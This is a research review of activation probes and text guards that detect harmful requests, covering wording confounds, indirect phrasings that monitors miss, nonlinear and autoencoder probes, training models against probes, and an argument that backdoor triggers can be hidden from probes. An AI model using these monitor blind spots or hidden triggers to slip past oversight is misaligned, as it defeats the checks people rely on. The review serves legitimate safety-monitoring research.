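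The refitted and nonlinear probes test whether the frozen linear probe was reading the wrong direction after fine-tuning. Refitting raised retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67, so fine-tuning had evidently rearranged some of the information there without destroying it. The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units, lost less than the frozen linear one but still lost about half. Neither probe closed the gap between the versions that weakened refusal and those that kept it.

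### Readable does not mean used

None of these checks shows that a model uses the harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token and leave open whether the change at the template's last token causes the weaker refusals or only accompanies them.

One seed of each LoRA run was also tested at intermediate checkpoints. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had already dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order suggests that the drop in retention may cause the rise in compliance, but it could also appear if the model doesn't use the direction that the probe reads. The judge records only whether the model complied, so if the tendency to refuse has to fall below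 some level before an answer changes, a probe that tracks this tendency will detect the decline early.

Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion experiment is good evidence that adding the harmfulness direction changes how a model answers a question about harm. It is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, which the model may produce by a different mechanism.

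## Experiments that vary wording and hold intent fixed

A detector that does well on ordinary datasets may be separating harmful requests from harmless ones by wording alone. To test this, researchers either reword a request without changing what it asks for, or keep the phrasing and change what it asks for.

### Why style is the hardest of the three to isolate

Researchers can vary harmfulness by choosing different topics. Style is harder to vary because the words that set the tone of a request also carry its content. For example, replacing "bomb" with "bread" removes an alarming word but also makes the request harmless. Deciding whether two differently worded requests ask for the same thing also takes judgement, whereas checking whether a model refused is fairly easy.

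Style also has several parts, which can change separately. These invented examples are all harmless:

| Part of style | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | "How do I kill a frozen program?" | "How do I close a frozen program?" |
| Imperative phrasing | "Write a plan for moving house in a week" | "I'm moving house in a week and don't know where to start" |
| Openly stated aim | "How can I get my aunt off the phone sooner?" | "How do some people keep calls with relatives short?" |

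Safety training can tie harmless wording to refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from the requests in a safety-training set but keep the rest of the wording. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals of the original requests, it refused all of the harmless ones, or 71% if the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers. With this mixed training, it refused 45% of versions reworded until they kept little of the original detail. Similar wording therefore explains some of the refusals, but not all. After comparable training, the model also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests.

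### Matched rewriting and factorial designs

In matched rewriting, researchers write versions of a request that each differ from it in one respect. They compare each version with its original, so differences in topic can't explain a change in the score. The weakness is that a rewrite may change more than they intended.

A factorial design combines every level of one property with every level of another. Suppose a detector flags 90% of blunt harmful requests, 60% of gentle harmful ones, 30% of blunt harmless ones and 5% of gentle harmless ones. The average effects, in percentage points, are

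$$\text{harm: } \frac{(90-30)+(60-5)}{2} = 57.5, \qquad \text{wording: } \frac{(90-60)+(30-5)}{2} = 27.5$$

An ordinary dataset would show only the 85-point difference between blunt harmful requests and gentle harmless ones. But if researchers fill the four groups with existing prompts, the groups may also differ in where the prompts came from.

### Harmless content in harmful phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the final-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

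They then had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by swapping harmful terms for harmless ones, preferably similar in sound or form, while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the cleaned requests as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful. (Some sentences in the paper treat the cleaned requests as harmful, but its later results make sense only if "harmless" is the correct answer.) Changing the type of probe did not help. On one Gemma model, logistic regression and a small neural network also got only about 23% to 30% right.

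Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to two cues. The first is "instructional patterns", their term for the phrasing and structure that harmful requests in these collections share. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests to remove those patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The second cue is trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

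The false alarms on cleaned requests are strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, because the harmful content was gone. The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless requests, so a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also recover. This is plausible given their own results, in which probes trained on two other collections of harmful questions missed 57% to 100% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

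The models' activations may still contain information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But this test used the original prompts, whose wording could have helped the models too.

### What word counts can explain

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a text classifier based on counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on the standard datasets. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a test of whether probes could tell unsafe assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topic. Its developers rejected the test because a word-frequency classifier did as well on it as a linear probe. Adding more examples of the same kind would not have helped, since the two classes would still have differed in wording.

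Probes can do much better than word-frequency classifiers on unfamiliar data. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to requests from an outside source and measured an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a frozen word-frequency classifier. The probes evidently detect something beyond the training vocabulary, which could be harmfulness but could also be a tone or an openly stated aim that different words can express.

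*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of linear probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. This means the probes scored most harmless prompts above most harmful ones. Probes that had only lost their information would have had an AUROC of around 0.5, so the edited prompts probably still contained cues that misled them.

### The same request at three levels of explicitness

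*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) changed the phrasing of harmful requests and kept the harm, the reverse of cleaning, which removes the harm and keeps the phrasing. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each had an indirect version that implies its aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that spells it out with nothing softened. One of the three was the original request, and a language model wrote the other two.

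Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing and differed in explicitness. Two people also checked a sample of 100 requests. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But their full ranking by explicitness matched the intended one in only 38% and 33% of cases, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect requests and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt requests.

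Karne sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests when they were indirect, 71 when they were direct and 12 when they were blunt. Qwen3-32B answered more of each version (482, 114 and 27).

Karne then tested three monitors that read Gemma's activations. One was a linear probe at the request's last token, and another was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token of the input. The last was a reimplementation of Latent Guard, the detector that compares a request with average harmful and harmless activations. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each monitor caught:

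| Monitor | Indirect, answered | Indirect, refused | Direct, answered | Direct, refused | Blunt, answered | Blunt, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 21% | 67% | 35% | 84% | 58% | 95% |
| Attention probe | 22% | 71% | 68% | 97% | 75% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 66% | 28% | 78% | 17% | 88% |

The blunt, answered column covers only 12 requests. At every level, every monitor caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. All three missed more than three quarters of the indirect requests that the model answered, although their AUROC against ordinary prompts was still 0.83 to 0.92. Reading the template's last token instead did not help, as a linear probe there caught 17% of the answered indirect requests. Four text guards (separate models that read only the request) also flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 flagged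 15% of all indirect requests and 94% of blunt ones.

Among requests at the same level, the answered ones might be less severe than the refused ones. Comparing versions of the same request avoids this problem. Karne identified 344 "flipped" requests, which the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. Karne's harm reading measures how far the activation at the request's last token lies along a harmfulness direction. From the blunt version to the softest answered one, this reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. The refusal reading, taken at the template's last token, fell by 5.7.

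The harmfulness signal at this token hardly changed in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which fine-tuned the model but kept the prompts the same. A signal can therefore be stable when the model changes and still depend heavily on how the user phrases the request.

### Is an indirect request a milder request?

If softer wording made a request less harmful, the model would be right to answer it and a monitor would be right to lower its score. To check whether it did, Karne had two automated graders judge each answer against the original request instead of the softened version. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%). Two people who also saw the original requests judged that 198 of 198 and 194 of 200 sampled answers gave usable help with those requests.

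These grades largely resolve the objection if harmfulness means that fulfilling the request would help to cause harm. But people who word a request differently may still differ in what they intend to do, even if the answer would be equally useful to all of them. Blunt versions may state a malicious aim, mention that the act is illegal or say whom it would hurt. Indirect versions may present the request as hypothetical or as part of a story.

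The rewriting instructions prohibited any stated malice or mention of illegality in the direct versions. The model refused 284 requests in both their blunt and direct versions but answered their indirect versions. The harm reading fell by 2.4 standard deviations between the direct and indirect versions. Removing openly stated malice can't explain that fall, although adding an innocent pretext could explain some of it.

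### Explicitness as a direction

These comparisons show that harm readings and verdicts change together with wording. To test whether an internal signal for explicitness can change a verdict by itself, Karne steered Qwen3Guard, one of the text guards. The explicitness direction $e$ is the average difference between a request's blunt and indirect activations, computed on half of the requests and scaled to length one. Karne added $\alpha\, s\, e$ to the activations, where $s$ is the average length of the shift from indirect to blunt, so $\alpha = 1$ adds one typical step. Karne applied the push at every token of the prompt and at eight layers, using indirect requests from the other half that the chat model had answered. The text stayed the same. The table gives the share of these requests that the guard flagged:

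| Strength $\alpha$ | Explicitness direction | Harm component removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A full step along the explicitness direction raised the share of requests the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. This might have happened only because the guard also represents blunt requests as more harmful, so Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lay along the guard's harmfulness direction. At $\alpha = 0.5$, flagging then rose by 31 points instead of 65. At a full step, it rose by 59 points instead of 74, while the harm reading barely changed. Karne rescaled the remaining direction to its original length, so these figures do not cleanly separate the effect of harm from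 the effect of wording. The guard may also represent harm along directions that the subtraction left in place.

The direction from harmless requests is better evidence that wording alone affects the verdict. Karne computed it from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it cannot depend on a difference between harmful and harmless content. It had nearly the same effect. A full step along it also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, so the direction meant to measure harm is evidently sensitive to explicitness too.

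That matters for interpreting the fall in the chat model's harm reading, which Karne attributes to the model judging softer requests less harmful. The harmfulness direction was also a difference in means, and the harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it may have differed in explicitness. Some of the fall may therefore come from the direction itself, and the model's assessment of harm may have changed less than the reading suggests. Karne did not steer the chat model or its probes, so the causal evidence covers only one guard model.

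### Training a guard to ignore wording

If a guard relies on wording because wording predicts the label, training it on examples of every style with both labels should reduce that reliance. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, using several choices of training data, and tested each version on the rest. Karne reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Caught: answered indirect requests | False alarms: indirect harmless prompts | False alarms: XSTest | Caught: 24 other harmful test sets |
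|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

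Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard also began to flag indirect wording in harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels removed most of those false alarms. False alarms on XSTest were harder to remove. They appeared even when the harmful requests kept their original wording, because the harmless training prompts contained few alarming words to balance those in the harmful requests. Adding harmless prompts with alarming words (last row) roughly halved the XSTest false alarms, but their rate was still twelve times that of the original guard.

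To reduce false alarms, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from OR-Bench, to the training set with the original wordings. The guard then caught only 4% of answered indirect requests. According to Karne, OR-Bench prompts are often indirect themselves, so a guard trained on them only with the label "safe" learned to discount indirect phrasing.

The same approach worked on Llama Guard 3, but with a larger increase in false alarms. Training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels raised the share of answered indirect requests it caught from 5% to 90%, but XSTest false alarms rose from 1.6% to 29.6%. The additions in the last row of the table brought false alarms down to 13.3%. Karne did not retrain the activation probes, so whether balanced data would fix them too is unknown.

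### Why the designs disagree

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) independently varied whether requests were harmful and whether they contained trigger words. Harm affected refusal more than trigger words did, with regression weights of 5.12 and 2.20 respectively. A harm probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.98 with or without trigger words.

Kwon's and Karne's experiments changed different parts of style, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kwon split harmful AdvBench requests into two groups by whether they contained words from a fixed list. A request without a listed word can still be an imperative that states its aim openly, and Karne's indirect versions changed both of those properties. Kwon's harm probe was also trained on AdvBench requests, so it could have scored both groups highly because of their shared phrasing. Its average score was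 only 0.49 on unsafe XSTest prompts, which are phrased differently.

The starting refusal rate also matters. The small Qwen model in Kwon's main test refused every harmful request, with or without trigger words, so the trigger words could not raise the rate. In a repeat of the test, SmolLM2, which refuses less often, refused 66% of harmful requests with trigger words and 59% of those without.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, started from requests that models had answered, which left more room for an increase. Adding one harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. To see what such words do to the activations, they combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harm-related word with a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt $p$ and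 word pair $w$, they split the difference between the two activations just before the reply into four parts:

$$x_{p,w}^{\text{harm}} - x_{p,w}^{\text{neutral}} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{p,w}$$

Here $\mu$ is the shift common to all combinations, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word pair and $I_{p,w}$ on their combination. In the most closely studied model, the common shift accounted for 30% of the total squared size of the differences and the word-specific part for 15%. Different harm-related words thus shift the activations in much the same direction. Across the eight models, how far a word shifted the activations along that direction also predicted how much refusal rose on prompts not used to find the direction.

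However, adding a word may change how the model interprets the request. In another test, Zhang and colleagues appended strongly alarming words to harmless prompts, and in 98.6% of the resulting refusals the model treated the word as part of what the user wanted. Some of the effect may therefore come from this change in interpretation rather than from vocabulary alone.

Controlling for one part of style does not control for the others. For example, a harm probe that is unaffected by trigger words may still depend on how explicitly a prompt states its aim. Removing alarming words from the test prompts would not reveal this if the prompts still stated their aims openly.

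## Linear, nonlinear and autoencoder-based probes compared

Karne's linear probe missed 79% of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered, possibly because no weighted sum of activation values can identify such requests. If so, a nonlinear probe might do better, as might one that uses SAE latents instead of raw activations.

### What a curved boundary adds

Suppose a researcher wants a probe to find requests with misleading wording, meaning harmful requests in gentle words and harmless ones in alarming words. Let $a$ be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if its wording is alarming and 0 otherwise. The probe should flag a request when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1.

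A linear probe flags a request when $w_1 a + w_2 b + c > 0$. To classify all four combinations correctly, it would have to satisfy

$$c \le 0, \qquad w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, and adding the outer two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. These contradict each other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. With one product term, a probe can get all four:

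| Request | $a$ | $b$ | Flag? | $a + b - 0.5$ | $a + b - 2ab - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain wording | 0 | 0 | no | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful, gentle wording | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 0 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, alarming wording | 1 | 1 | no | 1.5 | −0.5 |

This limit holds for a probe whose only inputs are $a$ and $b$. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, and an earlier layer may already have combined harm and wording and represented the result along a separate direction, which a linear probe could detect. If a linear probe fails, the activation may still contain the information in another form.

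A probe needs no product term to detect harmfulness, refusal or style alone, provided each has its own direction. A curved boundary helps if the model represents one concept in several ways, such as using different directions for different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found some variation of this kind, as did Maruyama and Pace.

Confounded training data is also a bigger problem for more flexible probes. In the invented training set of blunt, refused, harmful requests and gentle, answered, harmless ones, 64 rules fit the data perfectly. If each of the three properties has its own direction, a linear probe can represent 33 of those rules, while a flexible enough nonlinear probe can represent all 64. Even with a linear probe, mixed cases are needed to choose among the remaining 33.

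### When the probe does the computing

The product term classifies all four requests even if the model never compares content with wording, because the probe computes the comparison itself. Similarly, activations contain a lot of information about the words in a request, so a large enough probe could learn to classify harmfulness from those words, as a separate text classifier does. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model represents harm.

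Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, and the probe has to predict the label from the word's activation. A language model has no reason to represent random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which one. The measure of interest is

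$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a neural-network probe scores 93% and 88%. The neural-network probe is more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity (the gap between the two scores) is 5 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model being probed.

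Interventions can also mislead if the method is too flexible. In causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, usually with a linear map. They then change a variable through the map and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map's complexity, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A researcher using a powerful enough map could therefore appear to find a harm check in a network that has none.

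The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss what a model stores nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a nonlinear map's complexity against its accuracy. Their proof covers arbitrarily powerful maps, so it does not discredit every small nonlinear probe. The proof also matters less for monitoring, where a probe only has to classify new requests correctly, regardless of whether the model or the probe computes the distinction.

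### Combining scores from many tokens

A neural-network probe with one hidden layer takes a single vector as input, but a prompt has one vector per token. Averaging the vectors is simple, but it dilutes short harmful passages. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.01, while the maximum is 5.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot x_u)}$$

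The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe measures at each token. The probe is nonlinear because the weights depend on the activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) introduces MultiMax, a family of probe designs that classified long prompts more accurately than neural-network probes on averaged activations. It also reports that probes trained from different random starts vary a lot, especially nonlinear ones. Its developers therefore train many probes and keep those that do best on validation data. This selection is sensible for a monitor, but the variation is a reason for caution when using a probe to support a claim about the model, since two nonlinear probes with similar scores may have learned different rules.

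### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with products of activation values. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts from $z$, the average activation over all tokens of the prompt, and computes

$$P(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the activation onto a fitted vector $u_{k,r}$, raises the result to the power $k$ and multiplies it by a fitted weight $\lambda_{k,r}$. One squared term is enough for the four requests above, because $(a-b)^2$ is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise.

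Factoring the polynomial reduces the number of weights it needs. Each Gemma 3 27B activation has 5,376 numbers, so using a separate weight for every pair would require about 29 million. The factored form uses about 344,000 weights for each power and 1.4 million in all, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the terms one at a time. They fitted the linear probe, froze it, fitted the squared terms to improve its predictions, froze those, and so on up to the fifth power. Each shortened version is therefore a working classifier, and the monitor can stop early on easy prompts:

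1. Compute the linear probe's score and convert it to a probability.
2. If the probability is below a cutoff $\tau$ or above $1 - \tau$, return the verdict.
3. Otherwise add the next power and check again.
4. After the fifth power, return the verdict whatever the probability.

With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a prompt that scores 0.97 on the linear probe needs no further terms, while a prompt that scores 0.60 also needs the squared terms. On Gemma, this procedure often matched the full polynomial with little more compute than the linear probe, so the linear scores were evidently close to 0 or 1 for most prompts.

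The main test used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written adversarially. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five random seeds. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (precision).

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B base | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
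|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Products of pairs only | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial, fifth power | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.4 points. In some categories of harm, such as private information about individuals, the gain in accuracy on Gemma was close to 10 points. But every probe scored 95 to 98 on held-out prompts from the training collection, about ten points higher than on the test set, so the change of data lowered overall scores far more than the choice of probe raised them.

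Results on other datasets favour the polynomial probe more clearly. Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma probes unchanged to ToxicChat, a set of user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The polynomial probe caught 82% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the rest, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the polynomial probe had an F1 of 69.0 and the linear probe 66.3.

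The remaining false alarms resemble those that linear probes raise on alarming words. The polynomial probe and a neural-network probe both flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies and another for a profane, absurd paragraph on why drinking before a skydive is a bad idea. Oldfield and colleagues consider it reasonable to flag these requests and attribute the mismatch with the dataset's labels to different labelling standards. But neither request would help anyone cause harm, and the skydiving paragraph argues for safety. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

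Researchers can calculate exactly how much each term in a polynomial probe contributes to its score. The version with linear and squared terms gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions a score of 18.11, and the pairs of activation values that contributed most added only about 0.005 each. With so many tiny contributions, the calculation doesn't show which property of the request the probe detected.

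### Several boundaries instead of one

A detector can also combine many simple boundaries. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses up to 16 probes at the same layer and flags a token if any of them fires:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k, \qquad \text{flag if } \max_k z_k(x) > 0$$

The unflagged region has many flat sides, so the paper calls the detector a polytope. During fitting, no probe must flag any token of a harmless reply, while each token of a harmful reply is assigned one probe that must flag it. This lets different probes specialise in different kinds of harm.

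The function $\phi$ either leaves the activation unchanged or passes it through a ReLU layer, which makes the boundaries curved. Combining the two versions of $\phi$ with one or 16 probes gives four detectors. Even without the ReLU layer, 16 probes can represent rules that a single linear probe can't. Two probes, $a - b - 0.5$ and $b - a - 0.5$, are enough for the four requests above, since one of them is positive exactly when one property is present without the other.

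The comparison tests how well the detectors work as training signals. The researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour and a Mistral 7B that never had safeguards. They trained each model to write replies that a detector scores as harmless. During training, they froze the detector, updated it after every step, or refitted it from scratch after every step. The table shows how harmful the models' replies to 40 test requests were after training, from 0 to 1. Before training, the scores were 0.76 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral.

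| Detector during training | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, nonlinear polytope | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, nonlinear polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Updated | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The evidence that the polytope has an advantage over the linear probe is weak. With updated detectors, the polytope led to less harmful replies, which the paper's main text presents as an advantage. But refitting from scratch reversed the order on Llama, and in the full comparison all four detectors reached much the same balance between harmlessness and general ability. Varying the number of probes from 1 to 64 also made little difference. Some low scores were partly due to garbled replies, which were common on Mistral. Before training, the linear probe and the polytope separated harmful from harmless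 replies about equally well.

In a second experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with 16 linear probes. Using several boundaries seems to have mattered more in that experiment than curving them.

In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Llama answered a request about bombs with a dessert recipe after training. A newly fitted linear probe rated the reply harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may equally have been responding to an alarming word rather than to harmful content.

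### Probes on autoencoder latents

SAE-based probes take the SAE's latents as inputs. These latents cannot contain more information than the raw activation, because the SAE computes them from it. But a probe on the latents may be simpler. If a few latents correspond to the concepts that define harm, a probe that uses only those latents should be less likely to learn accidental differences between datasets.

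At Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this idea by detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A request kept its "harmful" label even when a jailbreak got the model to comply, so the label did not depend on refusal. They built the data as follows:

- The training prompts came from HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless), with formatting differences removed.
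- Some harmful requests had jailbreak text around them, which can make them look less harmful.
- Other prompts kept the harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as counting its words.
- The out-of-distribution set used other datasets, other jailbreaks and other innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals or listing synonyms.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples, and above 0.999 on the 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to outperform the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear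 probe.

To test whether the SAEs lost information, they also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAE, performance dropped by 0.002 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048 out of distribution. With the chat-trained SAE, it dropped by 0.002 and 0.039. The part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct therefore mattered little on ordinary test prompts and more out of distribution.

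Several explanations remain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly. The SAE may also have latents for accidental cues, which a sparse probe can pick as easily as the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance, which makes poor SAEs a plausible cause.

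In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing does not test whether an SAE divides activations into the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalise better, because a rule that uses few concepts does not necessarily transfer best. He thinks a fairer test would let people inspect the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs, whether because harmful intent is not a true concept of the model or because the SAEs are bad at finding it.

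The latents also revealed a difference in request style between the datasets. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, and all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe would have used this difference to detect "harm". Removing such differences probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison may understate what the SAE contributed.

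*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reaches similar conclusions on a much wider range of classification tasks. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently beat the ordinary methods alone. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, raw-activation probes also did better in the paper's out-of-distribution tests, and SAE probes had an advantage only with badly corrupted labels or perhaps very little data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the 2025 paper, reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. SAEs could expose accidental cues, but the team got similar results by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

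Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's maximum activation over the prompt. Smith and colleagues point out that, in the wider comparison, this method does not systematically beat attention probes on raw activations. The advantage may therefore come from how the probe combines tokens.

### Can a trigger be hidden from every probe?

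If a linear probe misses something, a natural response is to try a larger one. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that for some kinds of misbehaviour no efficient probe can work, linear or not. The argument concerns models that misbehave only on a certain set of inputs, called triggers, and it relies on two assumptions:

- Pseudorandom functions exist. Such a function has a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. Cryptographers widely assume this.
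- The model's triggers are defined by such a function. Whether an input is a trigger depends on the function's output for that input, with about half of all inputs on each side.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could predict triggers with accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. Anyone could then test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random by comparing the algorithm's predictions with the function's answers on new inputs. The predictions would be right more than half the time for the pseudorandom function and exactly half the time for a random one. That would break the first assumption, so no such algorithm exists. A nonlinear probe could memorise its training examples, but it would do no better than chance on new ones.

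Haralambiev extends this to activation probes, arguing that activations can be computed efficiently from the input. That step is doubtful because computing this model's activations requires the secret key contained in its weights, whereas the test in the proof uses only inputs and answers. Also, if the model replies differently to triggers, its activations must reflect the difference by the time it generates the first different token, and a probe at that point could learn to detect it from labelled examples. The proof does apply to a detector that uses only the text, or only activations from before the model has computed whether the input is a trigger.

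Haralambiev trained models to respond with hostility to questions about weight. This is a simple topic, unlike a pseudorandom set, so the experiments don't test the cryptographic case. One version gave the hostile reply directly, and another first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a deception probe flagged 96% of cases for the first version and 21% for the second, compared with 33% for the original model, which was never hostile. All the probes were differences in means, so the results don't show how nonlinear probes would perform. Haralambiev accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed on simpler triggers and that the real complexity of such justifications is unknown.

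The argument is weak for openly harmful requests, because no secret key determines whether a request for help with bank fraud is harmful. People can judge that from the text, researchers can collect labelled examples, and simple probes already do far better than chance on new requests. Indirect requests are harder for current probes, but Karne's human checkers could still recognise what those requests were for.

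### What developers run

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's production system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system runs a linear probe on all traffic. The probe reads the activations of every layer at each token and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

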